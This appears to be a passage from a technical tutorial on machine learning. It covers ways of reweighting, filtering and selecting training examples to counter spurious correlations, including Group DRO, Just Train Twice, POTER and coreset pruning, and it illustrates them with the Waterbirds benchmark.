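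To measure how hard the birds themselves are to recognise, she trains one network on 250 waterbirds and 250 landbirds, all on water backgrounds, and another on the same number of each on land backgrounds. The first recognises 90% of waterbirds on water and the second recognises 84% of waterbirds on land, so the estimated disparity is 6 points. An amplification factor of 1.2 would raise that to about 7 points, far less than the observed 35.

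The original network had seen many more waterbirds on water than on land, so this imbalance could still explain part of the gap. She retrains with 250 images from each of the four groups, including the same 250 waterbirds on land. Accuracy is now 92% for waterbirds on water and 85% for those on land. The network has seen no new waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on them has risen by 23 points, so the correlation was the main cause. The remaining gap of 7 points is about what she would expect from the difficulty of the birds.

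Other datasets could start with a similar weakness and give different results. Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy for waterbirds on water and on land.

| Test (invented results) | Mainly the background | Mainly hard birds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 97% / 62% | 97% / 62% | 97% / 45% |
| Clear or unclear errors corrected by moving the bird to water | 70% | 12% | 85% |
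| The same after moving it to other land | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One type of background at a time | 90% / 84% | 90% / 60% | 90% / 66% |
| 250 images from each group | 92% / 85% | 92% / 57% | 92% / 63% |

The last column describes a group that is both hard and bias-conflicting. This could happen if waterbirds on land were usually far from the camera or half hidden by branches. An engineer who ran only the swap test would blame only the background, because the swap corrects the largest share of errors by letting the network use the water to classify birds it can't recognise. The other tests show that the birds are also hard. Networks trained on one type of background at a time differ by 24 points, and balancing only reduces the gap from 52 points to 29.

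The two causes interact in such a group. When a bird is hard to see, the network gets less evidence from it during training, and using the background helps more. The engineer can't treat the 23 points that balancing removes as a constant effect of the correlation, because the number might be smaller if the birds were easier to see.

Her original difficulty scores don't help much in finding the hard birds, because they also reflect the backgrounds. She can compute new scores from a network trained on the balanced set, or score the bird and the background separately. With the balanced network, the half-hidden mergansers should rank near the top, and a sharp photo of a pelican in a forest should no longer do so.

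## Giving some examples more weight

Once the engineer knows why her network fails on waterbirds on land, the cheapest remedy is to keep the photographs she has and make some of them count for more. Each example *i* gets a weight *v*ᵢ, and training minimises

weighted loss = (1/*n*) · [*v*₁ · (loss on example 1) + … + *v*ₙ · (loss on example *n*)]

Giving an example a weight of 2 doubles its contribution to the loss gradient, much as if the training set contained it twice. Many implementations instead leave the loss unchanged and show the example twice as often. The algorithms differ in how they choose the weights, which determines whether they help with birds that are hard to classify, with misleading backgrounds, or with neither.

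### Weighting by loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, worked on networks that check about 100,000 places in each picture for objects. Nearly all of these places are empty and easy to classify, but together their small losses can outweigh those of the few objects. Focal loss shrinks the loss on easy examples. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label,

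focal loss = −(1 − *p*)ᵍ · log *p*

With *g* = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got the best results with *g* = 2, which multiplies the loss by 0.01 at *p* = 0.9 and by 0.81 at *p* = 0.1. The effect on the gradient is slightly different because the factor changes with *p*. Under cross-entropy, the gradients for these two examples have magnitudes of 0.1 and 0.9. Under focal loss, the magnitudes are about 0.003 and 1.1, so the hard example's gradient is about 380 times as large as the easy one's, instead of nine times.

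Focal loss only partly corrects a misleading background. In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, cross-entropy stopped pushing the network to rely on the background once its confidence reached 95%. With focal loss and *g* = 2, the same calculation gives 75%. The network would be less confident, but it would still classify a pelican in a forest as a landbird.

Hard-example mining goes further and trains only on the hard examples. One version computes the loss on a large random batch and keeps only the examples with the highest loss. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) tested this on data with deliberately corrupted labels. The examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly the corrupted ones, and performance suffered badly. Focal loss has the same weakness. Robust losses reduce the influence of examples with large errors, and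 Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as doing the opposite.

### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

Mindermann and colleagues propose a score that separates examples the network has yet to learn from examples it can't usefully learn. They ask how much one training step on an example would lower the loss on held-out data. Taking that step for every candidate would be far too slow, but Bayes' rule lets them turn the question around. Apart from a constant, the answer equals the current network's loss on the example minus the loss it would have after also training on the held-out data. They then replace the second network with a small one trained only on the held-out data, which gives

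RHO-loss = (current network's loss) − (loss of the network trained on held-out data)

The second term stays the same throughout training, so the algorithm computes it once per example. At each step, the algorithm draws a large batch, computes the difference for every example and trains on those with the largest differences.

These invented losses show how the score treats different images.

| Training image | Current loss | Held-out network's loss | Difference |
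|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp gull on the ocean, already learnt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Clear tern seen from below, not yet learnt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gull labelled "landbird" | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| The only phalarope | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Pelican in a forest; held-out data has the usual backgrounds | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Pelican in a forest; held-out data has random backgrounds | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Hard-example mining would choose the mislabelled gull first, while RHO-loss ranks the tern above it. The last two rows are an inference from the formula. If the held-out photographs have the same correlation as the training set, the small network also learns to rely on backgrounds. RHO-loss would then treat the pelican as unlearnable and neglect the examples that could correct the bias. Held-out data with random backgrounds would avoid this.

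The phalarope's low score is deliberate, because training on it helps with few held-out images. But Feldman argues that skipping all such examples can lower accuracy by several points.

On Clothing-1M, a million photographs from the web with many wrong labels, RHO-loss reached the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps and ended 2 points higher. Mindermann and colleagues used the same small network for all their runs, and its accuracy was only 62%. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a test of efficient training methods on language models, lists three sources of extra computation: training the held-out network, running it over the whole training set, and computing losses for examples that the algorithm then discards. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that choosing from a batch ten times as large takes about 3.3 times as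 much computation as the training step itself. At that ratio, an 18-fold saving in steps would become roughly a fourfold saving in computation, unless extra machines did the selection.

### Balancing the groups

If someone has labelled the background of every training image, the weights don't need to depend on the loss. Balanced group weights make each group count equally. With *m* groups and *n*₍g₎ images in group *g*,

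weight of each image in group *g* = *n* / (*m* · *n*₍g₎)

On Waterbirds, the weight is 0.34 for a landbird on land, 6.5 for a landbird on water, 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 1.1 for a waterbird on water. A waterbird on land therefore counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

In the set of 1,000 photographs, balancing gives each of the 50 conflicting images 19 times the weight of an aligned one. At the start of training, the aligned images push the network towards using the background with a total force of 475, and the conflicting images push it away with the same force. These forces cancel, while every image still pushes the network towards using the bird.

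Sagawa and colleagues compared balanced weights with ordinary training and with their own method, Group DRO, on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Balanced weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
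| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs with negation words | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Balanced weights did slightly worse than no weights on the sentence pairs. Sagawa and colleagues think the rare group got too much emphasis and the others too little. Group size doesn't measure difficulty, so a small, easy group may get far more weight than it needs.

### Group DRO

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the weights during training according to how badly the network does on each group. It looks for the network that minimises

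the largest, over all groups, of (average loss on the group)

Each group has a share *q*₍g₎ of the weight, and the shares add up to 1. When training reaches an example from group *g*, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Multiply *q*₍g₎ by exp(η₍q₎ · loss on the example), where η₍q₎ sets how fast the shares change.
2. Divide all the shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by *q*₍g₎.

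Suppose the four groups start with shares of 0.25 and η₍q₎ is 0.5, a large value that makes the effect easy to see. A waterbird on land with a loss of 1.5 raises its group's share to 0.41, while a gull on the ocean with a loss of 0.1 would raise its group's share only to 0.26. A group that keeps producing high losses soon dominates training, and its share falls once other groups do worse. Updating the shares adds less than 5% to the running time.

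Sagawa and colleagues show that fixed weights can't always find the best compromise between two groups. When the loss has several minima, as it does in neural networks, that compromise may lie at a point that doesn't minimize any weighted average of the two groups' losses.

They also found that small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. In one network, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. They therefore added *C*/√*n*₍g₎ to each group's loss, where *n*₍g₎ is the group's number of training examples and *C* is chosen on validation data. At *C* = 2, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

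### Weighting without group labels

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) instead uses the errors of an ordinary network. It trains that network for a limited number of epochs, collects the training images the network gets wrong, and trains a new network on a dataset that repeats those images many times. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%.

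The set of errors was far from pure. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. Together with the other figures that Liu and colleagues report, this implies about 257 images:

| Group | Images in the error set (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 49 |
| Landbird on water | 69 |
| Waterbird on water | 136 |
| Landbird on land | 4 |

More than half of the repeated images have the usual background. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassifies many waterbirds on water because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Repeating those images also helps, since accuracy on the worst group dropped by six points when they were not repeated.

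In another experiment, they replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86%. The method therefore seems to work by changing how much weight each group gets, not by showing the network the hardest birds more often.

Choosing the errors only once also seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues updated the error set every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy dropped to 77.1%, but updating it every 50 epochs did no harm. They also tried training at every step on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, and worst-group accuracy was only 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among those examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%.

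Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. The first learns to be biased, using the same generalised cross-entropy as Jung and colleagues:

loss = (1 − *p*^*r*) / *r*, with *r* between 0 and 1

Its gradient is *p*^*r* times the gradient of cross-entropy. With *r* = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.32 at *p* = 0.1, the reverse of focal loss. The second network learns from ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

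weight = (biased network's loss) / (biased network's loss + second network's loss)

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Training image | Biased network's *p* | Second network's *p* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp gull on the ocean | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Blurred grebe on a lake | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Sharp pelican in a forest | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Gull on the ocean, labelled "landbird" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

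The ratio distinguishes the grebe from the pelican better than the second network's loss would. The grebe gets little weight because it is hard for the second network but easy for the biased one, which uses the lake. The mislabelled gull still gets a lot of weight because it is hard for both networks.

On coloured digits with 99.5% aligned examples, Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the group labels, reached 59.7%. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, Learning from Failure reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group.

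Choosing the settings for either method still requires group labels on a validation set. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy, Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and Learning from Failure to 44.1%, both below ordinary training. The validation set can be small, though. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with 119 labelled images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

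### Why weights can stop mattering

A weight of 62 makes little difference to an example whose loss is almost zero. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog", but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to it. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison favours the differently weighted networks, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, but it still suggests that the weights had lost most of their influence.

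A calculation with two examples shows why. Once the network classifies an example correctly by a large margin *m*, its cross-entropy loss is about e^(−*m*), and so is its push. Let the first example have weight 62 and the second weight 1. Their pushes balance when

62 · e^(−*m*₁) = e^(−*m*₂), or *m*₁ − *m*₂ = log 62 ≈ 4.1

A difference of 4.1 is large when the margins are around 5. But the network can always lower its loss by making its outputs larger, and when the margins reach 100, a difference of 4.1 is only about 4% of the margin. The boundary between the classes therefore ends up almost where it would have been without weights. For linear networks, Byrd and Lipton cite proofs that the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on where the examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal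 account of the effect for deep networks.

Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect with an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small and so stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. They find the L2 remedy unsatisfying because it makes the influence of the example weights depend on an unrelated setting.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem with Group DRO. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss on any group, so there is no worst group left to emphasise. These are their results for the worst group of Waterbirds.

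| Training | Ordinary: training images | Ordinary: test images | Group DRO: training images | Group DRO: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard settings | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ordinary training much worse, because a network that can't memorise the 56 waterbirds on land misclassifies them. Group DRO forces the network to learn a rule that covers them. Under standard settings, Group DRO scored 17 points higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues say it brings no improvement in that case. Their claim does hold on CelebA, where both methods reached 41.1%. A strong L2 penalty did not help on the sentence pairs, though early stopping did.

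Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit. They trained a small network on four kinds of digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare ones from each other by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all of these distinctions by step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is proportional to 1/σ, where σ measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the table of labels. If the common classes are *R* times as large, their σ is about √*R* times as large, so the network takes √*R* times as long to separate the rare classes. Weights proportional to 1/√(class size) cancel this factor exactly. The end of training is the same with or without weights. The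 model covers rare classes but leaves out the input images, so it can't show whether weights would make a network rely on beaks rather than backgrounds.

Changing the loss function is another way to preserve the weights' effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that for linear classifiers the weights keep their influence if the loss shrinks polynomially instead of exponentially. With a loss of 1/*m*, each push is 1/*m*², and the two examples balance at *m*₁/*m*₂ = √62 ≈ 7.9, however long training lasts. In the paper's experiments, such losses also helped neural networks that fit all their training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights in last-layer retraining, where the number of trainable values is closer to the number of examples and the network can't fit every example.

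### How the methods compare

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects worst-group accuracies for a dozen methods, some of which do more than reweight. "Training" and "validation" indicate which data a method needs group labels for.

| Method | What it does | Group labels | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | Civil-Comments |
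|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights all examples equally | None | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Group DRO | Emphasises the group with the highest loss | Training, validation | 73.1% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| LISA | Blends pairs of examples | Training, validation | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced groups | Training, validation | 59.8% | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
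| PDE | Starts with balanced groups and gradually adds data | Training, validation | 72.6% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Repeats early errors | Validation | 67.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| CnC | Pulls together images with one label but different predictions | Validation | – | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| SSA | Guesses the groups, then uses Group DRO | Validation | 71.1% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
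| AFR | Retrains the last layer with more weight on poorly fitted examples | Validation | 53.5% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| GIC | Guesses the groups by comparing two datasets | Validation | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| LEIA | Corrects the outputs where errors concentrate | Validation | 56.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| POTER | Weights by optimal transport | Validation | 72.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |

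Most of the figures come from the methods' original papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. The digits have 25% wrong labels by design, which limits accuracy to about 75%. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the best methods that use only validation labels now match Group DRO. On CivilComments the methods' scores are closer together, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as Group DRO.

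The gains come with lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy falls from 97.3% with ordinary training to 92.7% with both Group DRO and POTER, and to 89.3% with Just Train Twice.

### When the labels are wrong

Jo and colleagues then flipped a random share of the training labels and reran several methods. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. The figures for Just Train Twice and END, a method designed for noisy labels, come from END's own paper.

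| Method | No labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Methods that select high-loss examples fail because a high loss now usually means a wrong label. With 30% of labels flipped, the rule that uses only the background makes about 1,535 predictions that differ from the labels. About 1,367 of these are for mislabelled images with usual backgrounds, and 168 are for correctly labelled images with unusual backgrounds. Wrong labels therefore account for 89% of the rule's apparent errors, so a method that repeats those images mostly trains the network on wrong labels, such as "landbird" for a gull on the ocean.

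Group labels don't solve the problem if the groups are defined by the given labels. About 1,049 landbirds on land are now labeled "waterbird", while only 39 of the real waterbirds on land keep that label. The group that Group DRO is supposed to protect would consist almost entirely of landbirds.

On CivilComments, Group DRO also fell, from 69.0% to 50.1%, but AFR fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. Jo and colleagues chose AFR's settings on clean validation data, and they explain that these settings gave nearly equal weight to all comments with the same label. AFR also balances toxic and non-toxic comments, which matters most on that dataset.

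### Weights from optimal transport

POTER, the method that Jo and colleagues propose, chooses weights by comparing the training images with a small reference set that has the desired mix of groups, rather than by using the loss. It compares them using optimal transport, the problem of moving a set of piles into a set of holes with the least total work. Here each training image is a pile, each reference image is a hole, and the work needed for a move depends on how different the two images look.

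1. Build the reference set from validation images with known labels and groups. For the standard benchmark, Jo and colleagues used 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land. For randomly flipped labels, they used equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images within each class.
2. Turn every image into an embedding with a pretrained network. The cost of moving a training image to a reference image is the squared distance between their embeddings if they have the same label, and infinite otherwise. Without this restriction, a landbird on water could match a waterbird on water because of their shared background.
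3. Solve the transport problem separately for each label. The solution gives each training image a number *f*ᵢ, its dual potential, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image's pile were slightly larger.
4. Give each image a weight of exp(−*f*ᵢ/τ), divided by the sum over all images. A small τ makes the weights more unequal. Then rescale the weights so that every label has the same total, and cap the largest ones.
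5. Train a network once in the ordinary way, drawing images in proportion to their weights.

Suppose four training images have the label "waterbird", three on water and one on land, and the reference set has one waterbird on each background. Images on different backgrounds are a distance of 1 apart, and images on the same background have identical embeddings. Each training image has a mass of ¼, and each reference image must receive ½. The water images have ¾ between them, so ¼ has to move a distance of 1 to the land reference. Any mass shifted from the land image to the water images would also have to move that distance, so *f* is 1 higher for the water images. With τ = 0.5, the land image gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of each water image.

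A method based on distance to the nearest reference image would give all four the same weight, since each has a perfect match. When Jo and colleagues replaced optimal transport with such distances on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" competes with real waterbirds for the reference images. Its embedding is farther from the reference embeddings than theirs are, so it gets a high *f* and a low weight. On clean data, the average weights for the larger Waterbirds groups are close to balanced group weights, but waterbirds on land average about 10 instead of 21. Weights also vary within a group. For example, a waterbird against a mixture of water and land gets a higher weight than one on open water.

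Random flips affect all groups equally, so Jo and colleagues also put wrong labels only in the small groups. KNN-RAD corrects an image's label using the labels of similar images, which fails when most of those are wrong too. As the share of wrong labels in the small groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER's fell from 90.0% to 78.3%.

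The method depends on a validation set with clean labels and known groups. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Jo and colleagues reduced the reference set to about 60 images and still reached 89.8% accuracy, but they used the full validation set to choose the settings. When 30% of the reference set's labels were wrong, accuracy was 82.5%. Without group labels it was 89.3%, helped by a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. They leave open what happens if a group is missing altogether.

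There are two further reasons for caution. First, Jo and colleagues chose a different reference set for random flips than for flips in the small groups, and an engineer usually wouldn't know which kind of error her data contains. Second, the embeddings must already distinguish the birds. Three different networks provided good embeddings for Waterbirds, but all had learned from large collections of photographs. If the core feature were one their training had never required, such as a subtle sign of disease in a scan, the embedding of a mislabelled image might lie among those of correctly labelled ones.

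### When to give a hard group more weight

Weighting suits a hard group if its labels are right, its images contain enough detail, and the network has learned little from the group because the group is small. Half-hidden mergansers may be such a case. The engineer should use moderate weights and stop training before the network has memorised the images. Weights will probably help less than new photographs would, as Bell and Sagun found with faces.

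Giving a group more weight does harm when the network can't do better on that group. Suppose the waterbirds on land are so blurred that the lowest achievable loss on them is 0.5, while the loss on every other group is 0.1. Group DRO keeps moving weight to the blurred birds, and its objective doesn't get worse until another group's loss also reaches 0.5. At that point, the network would assign a probability of only about 61% to the correct label of a typical sharp gull. Balanced weights at least stay fixed, but they can also waste much of the training on images from which the network can learn nothing more. In principle, one could subtract a separately trained network's remaining loss on each group from the group's current loss, as RHO-loss does for single examples.

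If the network does poorly on the group because of the images' backgrounds, large weights are easier to justify, since with them the background no longer helps the network fit the training data. The choice of which images in the group to upweight matters little, as the experiment with the swapped error set on Waterbirds showed.

In either case, the engineer should check the labels before she increases any weights. For a dataset the size of Waterbirds, a birdwatcher could check an error set of about 257 images in an afternoon. If a tenth of those labels were wrong, repeating each image 50 times would add about 1,300 mislabeled examples to the training data.

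## Removing or selecting examples

Deleting an image is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. This is appropriate for a gull labelled "landbird" if no one can correct the label, but an automatic filter may also delete a clear image of a pelican in a bamboo forest, which is usually worth keeping.

### Filtering out wrong labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for label errors by comparing each label with the prediction of a network that has not trained on that example. The method has five steps:

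1. Split the training set into parts. For each part, train a network on the other parts and record the probabilities it gives to the images left out.
2. For each class, take all the images with that label and average the probability they get for it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the image's likely true class. If no class qualifies, leave the image out of the count.
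4. Count the images for each combination of given label and likely true class. Images for which the two differ are suspected errors.
5. Remove the suspected errors and train a new network, giving each class extra weight to make up for the images it lost.

The thresholds correct for the networks' tendency to be more confident about some classes than others. In this invented example, the networks rely heavily on backgrounds. The threshold is 0.90 for "landbird" and 0.80 for "waterbird".

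| Training image | Given label | P(landbird) | P(waterbird) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp gull on the ocean | waterbird | 0.02 | 0.98 | stays |
| Gull on the ocean | landbird | 0.04 | 0.96 | removed |
| Gull in front of a forest | landbird | 0.91 | 0.09 | stays |
| The only phalarope, on a lake | waterbird | 0.55 | 0.45 | stays |
| Sharp pelican in a bamboo forest | waterbird | 0.92 | 0.08 | removed |
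| Blurred merganser among trees | waterbird | 0.93 | 0.07 | removed |

The method keeps the phalarope because neither probability reaches its threshold. A cruder filter that removed every misclassified image would have deleted it. But the method removes the correctly labeled pelican and merganser, and it keeps the mislabeled gull in front of the forest.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual picture. For example, annotators confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but are equally likely to do so for any leopard picture. They prove that under certain conditions the method finds the label errors exactly, even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. Networks that are confidently wrong about a whole group can't meet those conditions, because their mistakes look like label errors.

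The ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds misclassified 40% of new waterbirds on land. If the networks in step 1 did equally badly, a rough estimate is that the filter could remove up to 22 of the 56 such examples. Removing 22 would raise the share of waterbirds with water behind them from 95% to 96.9%, so cleaning the labels would strengthen the spurious correlation. Filtering by area under the margin carries the same risk, since Fazla and Hashemi list it among the scores that the spurious feature dominates.

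The method works well on ordinary benchmarks. Northcutt and colleagues report that it outperformed seven other methods on CIFAR photographs with noisy labels, and that cleaning ImageNet moderately improved accuracy. They also used it to estimate that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. Such labels are arguably not wrong, so the examples the method flags need to be checked.

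*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses the method only to flag possible label errors, which people then review. A birdwatcher would see that the pelican's label is right. The flagged images that reviewers find correctly labelled are also useful, because the network is confidently wrong about them, and a background they share may be a spurious feature. The method accepts probabilities from any model, so an engineer could also use those from a network trained on balanced groups.

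### Keeping the hard examples or the easy ones

People also remove correctly labelled examples, because many are redundant. They try to find a coreset, a small part of the training set that can be used in place of the whole. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) recommends keeping the hardest examples when data are plentiful and the easiest when data are scarce.

They derive the rule for a simple linear classifier. Each input *x* is a list of *N* random numbers, and a fixed direction *T*, the "teacher", determines its label *y*: 1 if *T*·*x* is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin *y*(*T*·*x*) measures how far an example lies from the boundary between the two labels, so examples with small margins are hard. A second classifier, the "student", trains on a selected part of the data to recover *T*.

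An even simpler student shows why easy examples help when data are scarce. It averages *y*·*x* over the *P* examples it keeps and takes the result as its direction. If *m* is the average margin of those examples and *T* has length 1, the angle between student and teacher satisfies

cos(angle) ≈ *m* / √(*m*² + *N*/*P*)

and the test error is the angle divided by 180°. With *P* = *N*, choosing half of a dataset gives these results:

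- The easiest half has an average margin of 1.27, and the error is 21%.
- A random half has an average margin of 0.80, and the error is 29%.
- The hardest half has an average margin of 0.32, and the error is 40%.

A hard example contains little of the teacher's direction and as much noise as any other. But once the student has roughly found the direction, it classifies examples far from the boundary correctly, so only examples near the boundary can help rule out the remaining wrong directions. A student that fits every example can use them this way, unlike the averaging student.

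In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, error falls in proportion to 1/*P* when a model trains on *P* randomly chosen examples. If it trains on only a fixed share of the hardest examples, error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the slower rate. Keeping a smaller share as the original dataset grows preserves the exponential fall. When they ranked CIFAR-10 photographs by EL2N and trained a ResNet-18, they found, as in the theory, that the best examples to keep change from easy to hard as the dataset grows.

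The theory assumes that every label is right and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. It therefore concerns average accuracy and doesn't cover spurious features. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested the selection policies on data with spurious features. Some of their EL2N results are below, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and share kept | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, groups balanced |
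|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 40% | 58.2% (96.6%) | 74.6% (98.0%) | 30.2% (95.2%) | 83.3% (97.7%) |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 44.7% (95.3%) | 31.9% (85.2%) | 24.8% (94.8%) | 89.0% (92.2%) |
| MetaShift, 40% | 73.8% (88.3%) | 78.5% (90.6%) | 58.6% (86.4%) | 78.5% (87.2%) |
| MetaShift, 5% | 55.4% (85.4%) | 6.2% (33.0%) | 50.3% (83.0%) | 75.4% (87.5%) |
| Sentence pairs, 5% | 32.5% (69.4%) | 3.2% (17.5%) | 37.7% (64.4%) | 62.3% (69.4%) |
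| CelebA, 40% | 58.9% (93.4%) | 38.3% (94.9%) | 79.0% (88.0%) | 71.1% (92.6%) |

The average accuracies mostly follow the rule. With 5% of the data, training on the easiest examples beats training on the hardest by 10 points on Waterbirds and by about 50 on MetaShift. But the network that averages 94.8% on Waterbirds gets only 24.8% on the worst group. The easiest images are nearly all bias-aligned, so keeping only those removes the examples that could have corrected the bias.

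### Why a less biased coreset can give a worse model

Selecting the hardest examples weakens the spurious correlation because they include many bias-conflicting ones. Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes in each coreset and measured its bias level. For two balanced and equally skewed classes, the bias level is twice the share of bias-aligned examples.

For coresets with 10% of UrbanCars-C, choosing the hardest images by EL2N gave a bias level of 1.54 (about 77% aligned images), compared with 1.92 (about 96%) for random images and 2.0 (about 100%) for the easiest.

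Scores based on distances between embeddings changed the bias level less, and Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that they carry a lower risk of making bias worse. On Waterbirds, however, coresets chosen by distance to the nearest cluster centre had bias levels from 1.89 to 2.00, against 1.87 for a random choice. A level of 2.00 is the maximum for two balanced classes and means that at least one background appears behind only one kind of bird. The easiest 10% by this score gave a worst-group accuracy of 23.9%, compared with 40.5% for a random choice.

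A lower bias level also did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. One reason is that the hardest examples in each group are often poor training data, as the earlier comparison of group-balanced selections suggested. These include mislabeled images and images too unusual to be useful. In several of the smallest coresets, leaving out the hardest 3% raised worst-group accuracy even though it raised the bias level.

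On sentence pairs, the network trained on the hardest 5% of examples did worse than guessing. It was right only 17.5% of the time, while guessing among the three labels gives about 33% accuracy. It must have learned something close to the reverse of the usual rules, probably because many of those pairs have wrong labels or contain words that normally indicate a different label.

The training schedule may add to the problem. Dharmasiri and colleagues used the same number of training steps for every coreset, so a network given 5% of Waterbirds was trained on each image 2,000 times and could easily have memorised them.

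They recommend keeping the hardest examples as long as the coreset is large enough to match the average accuracy of a random one. Their CelebA results don't support this. Training on the hardest 40% of the photographs gave higher average accuracy than training on a random 40%, but worst-group accuracy was 21 points lower. The easiest 40% gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Doubtful hair-colour labels among the hardest photographs could explain this, but the experiment doesn't test it.

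### The few examples that carry the reliance

A coreset of easy images leaves out both the blurred grebe on a lake and the pelican in the forest. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) shows that removing images like the pelican increases a model's reliance on a spurious feature, while removing images like the grebe reduces it. Images like the grebe can be responsible for most of that reliance.

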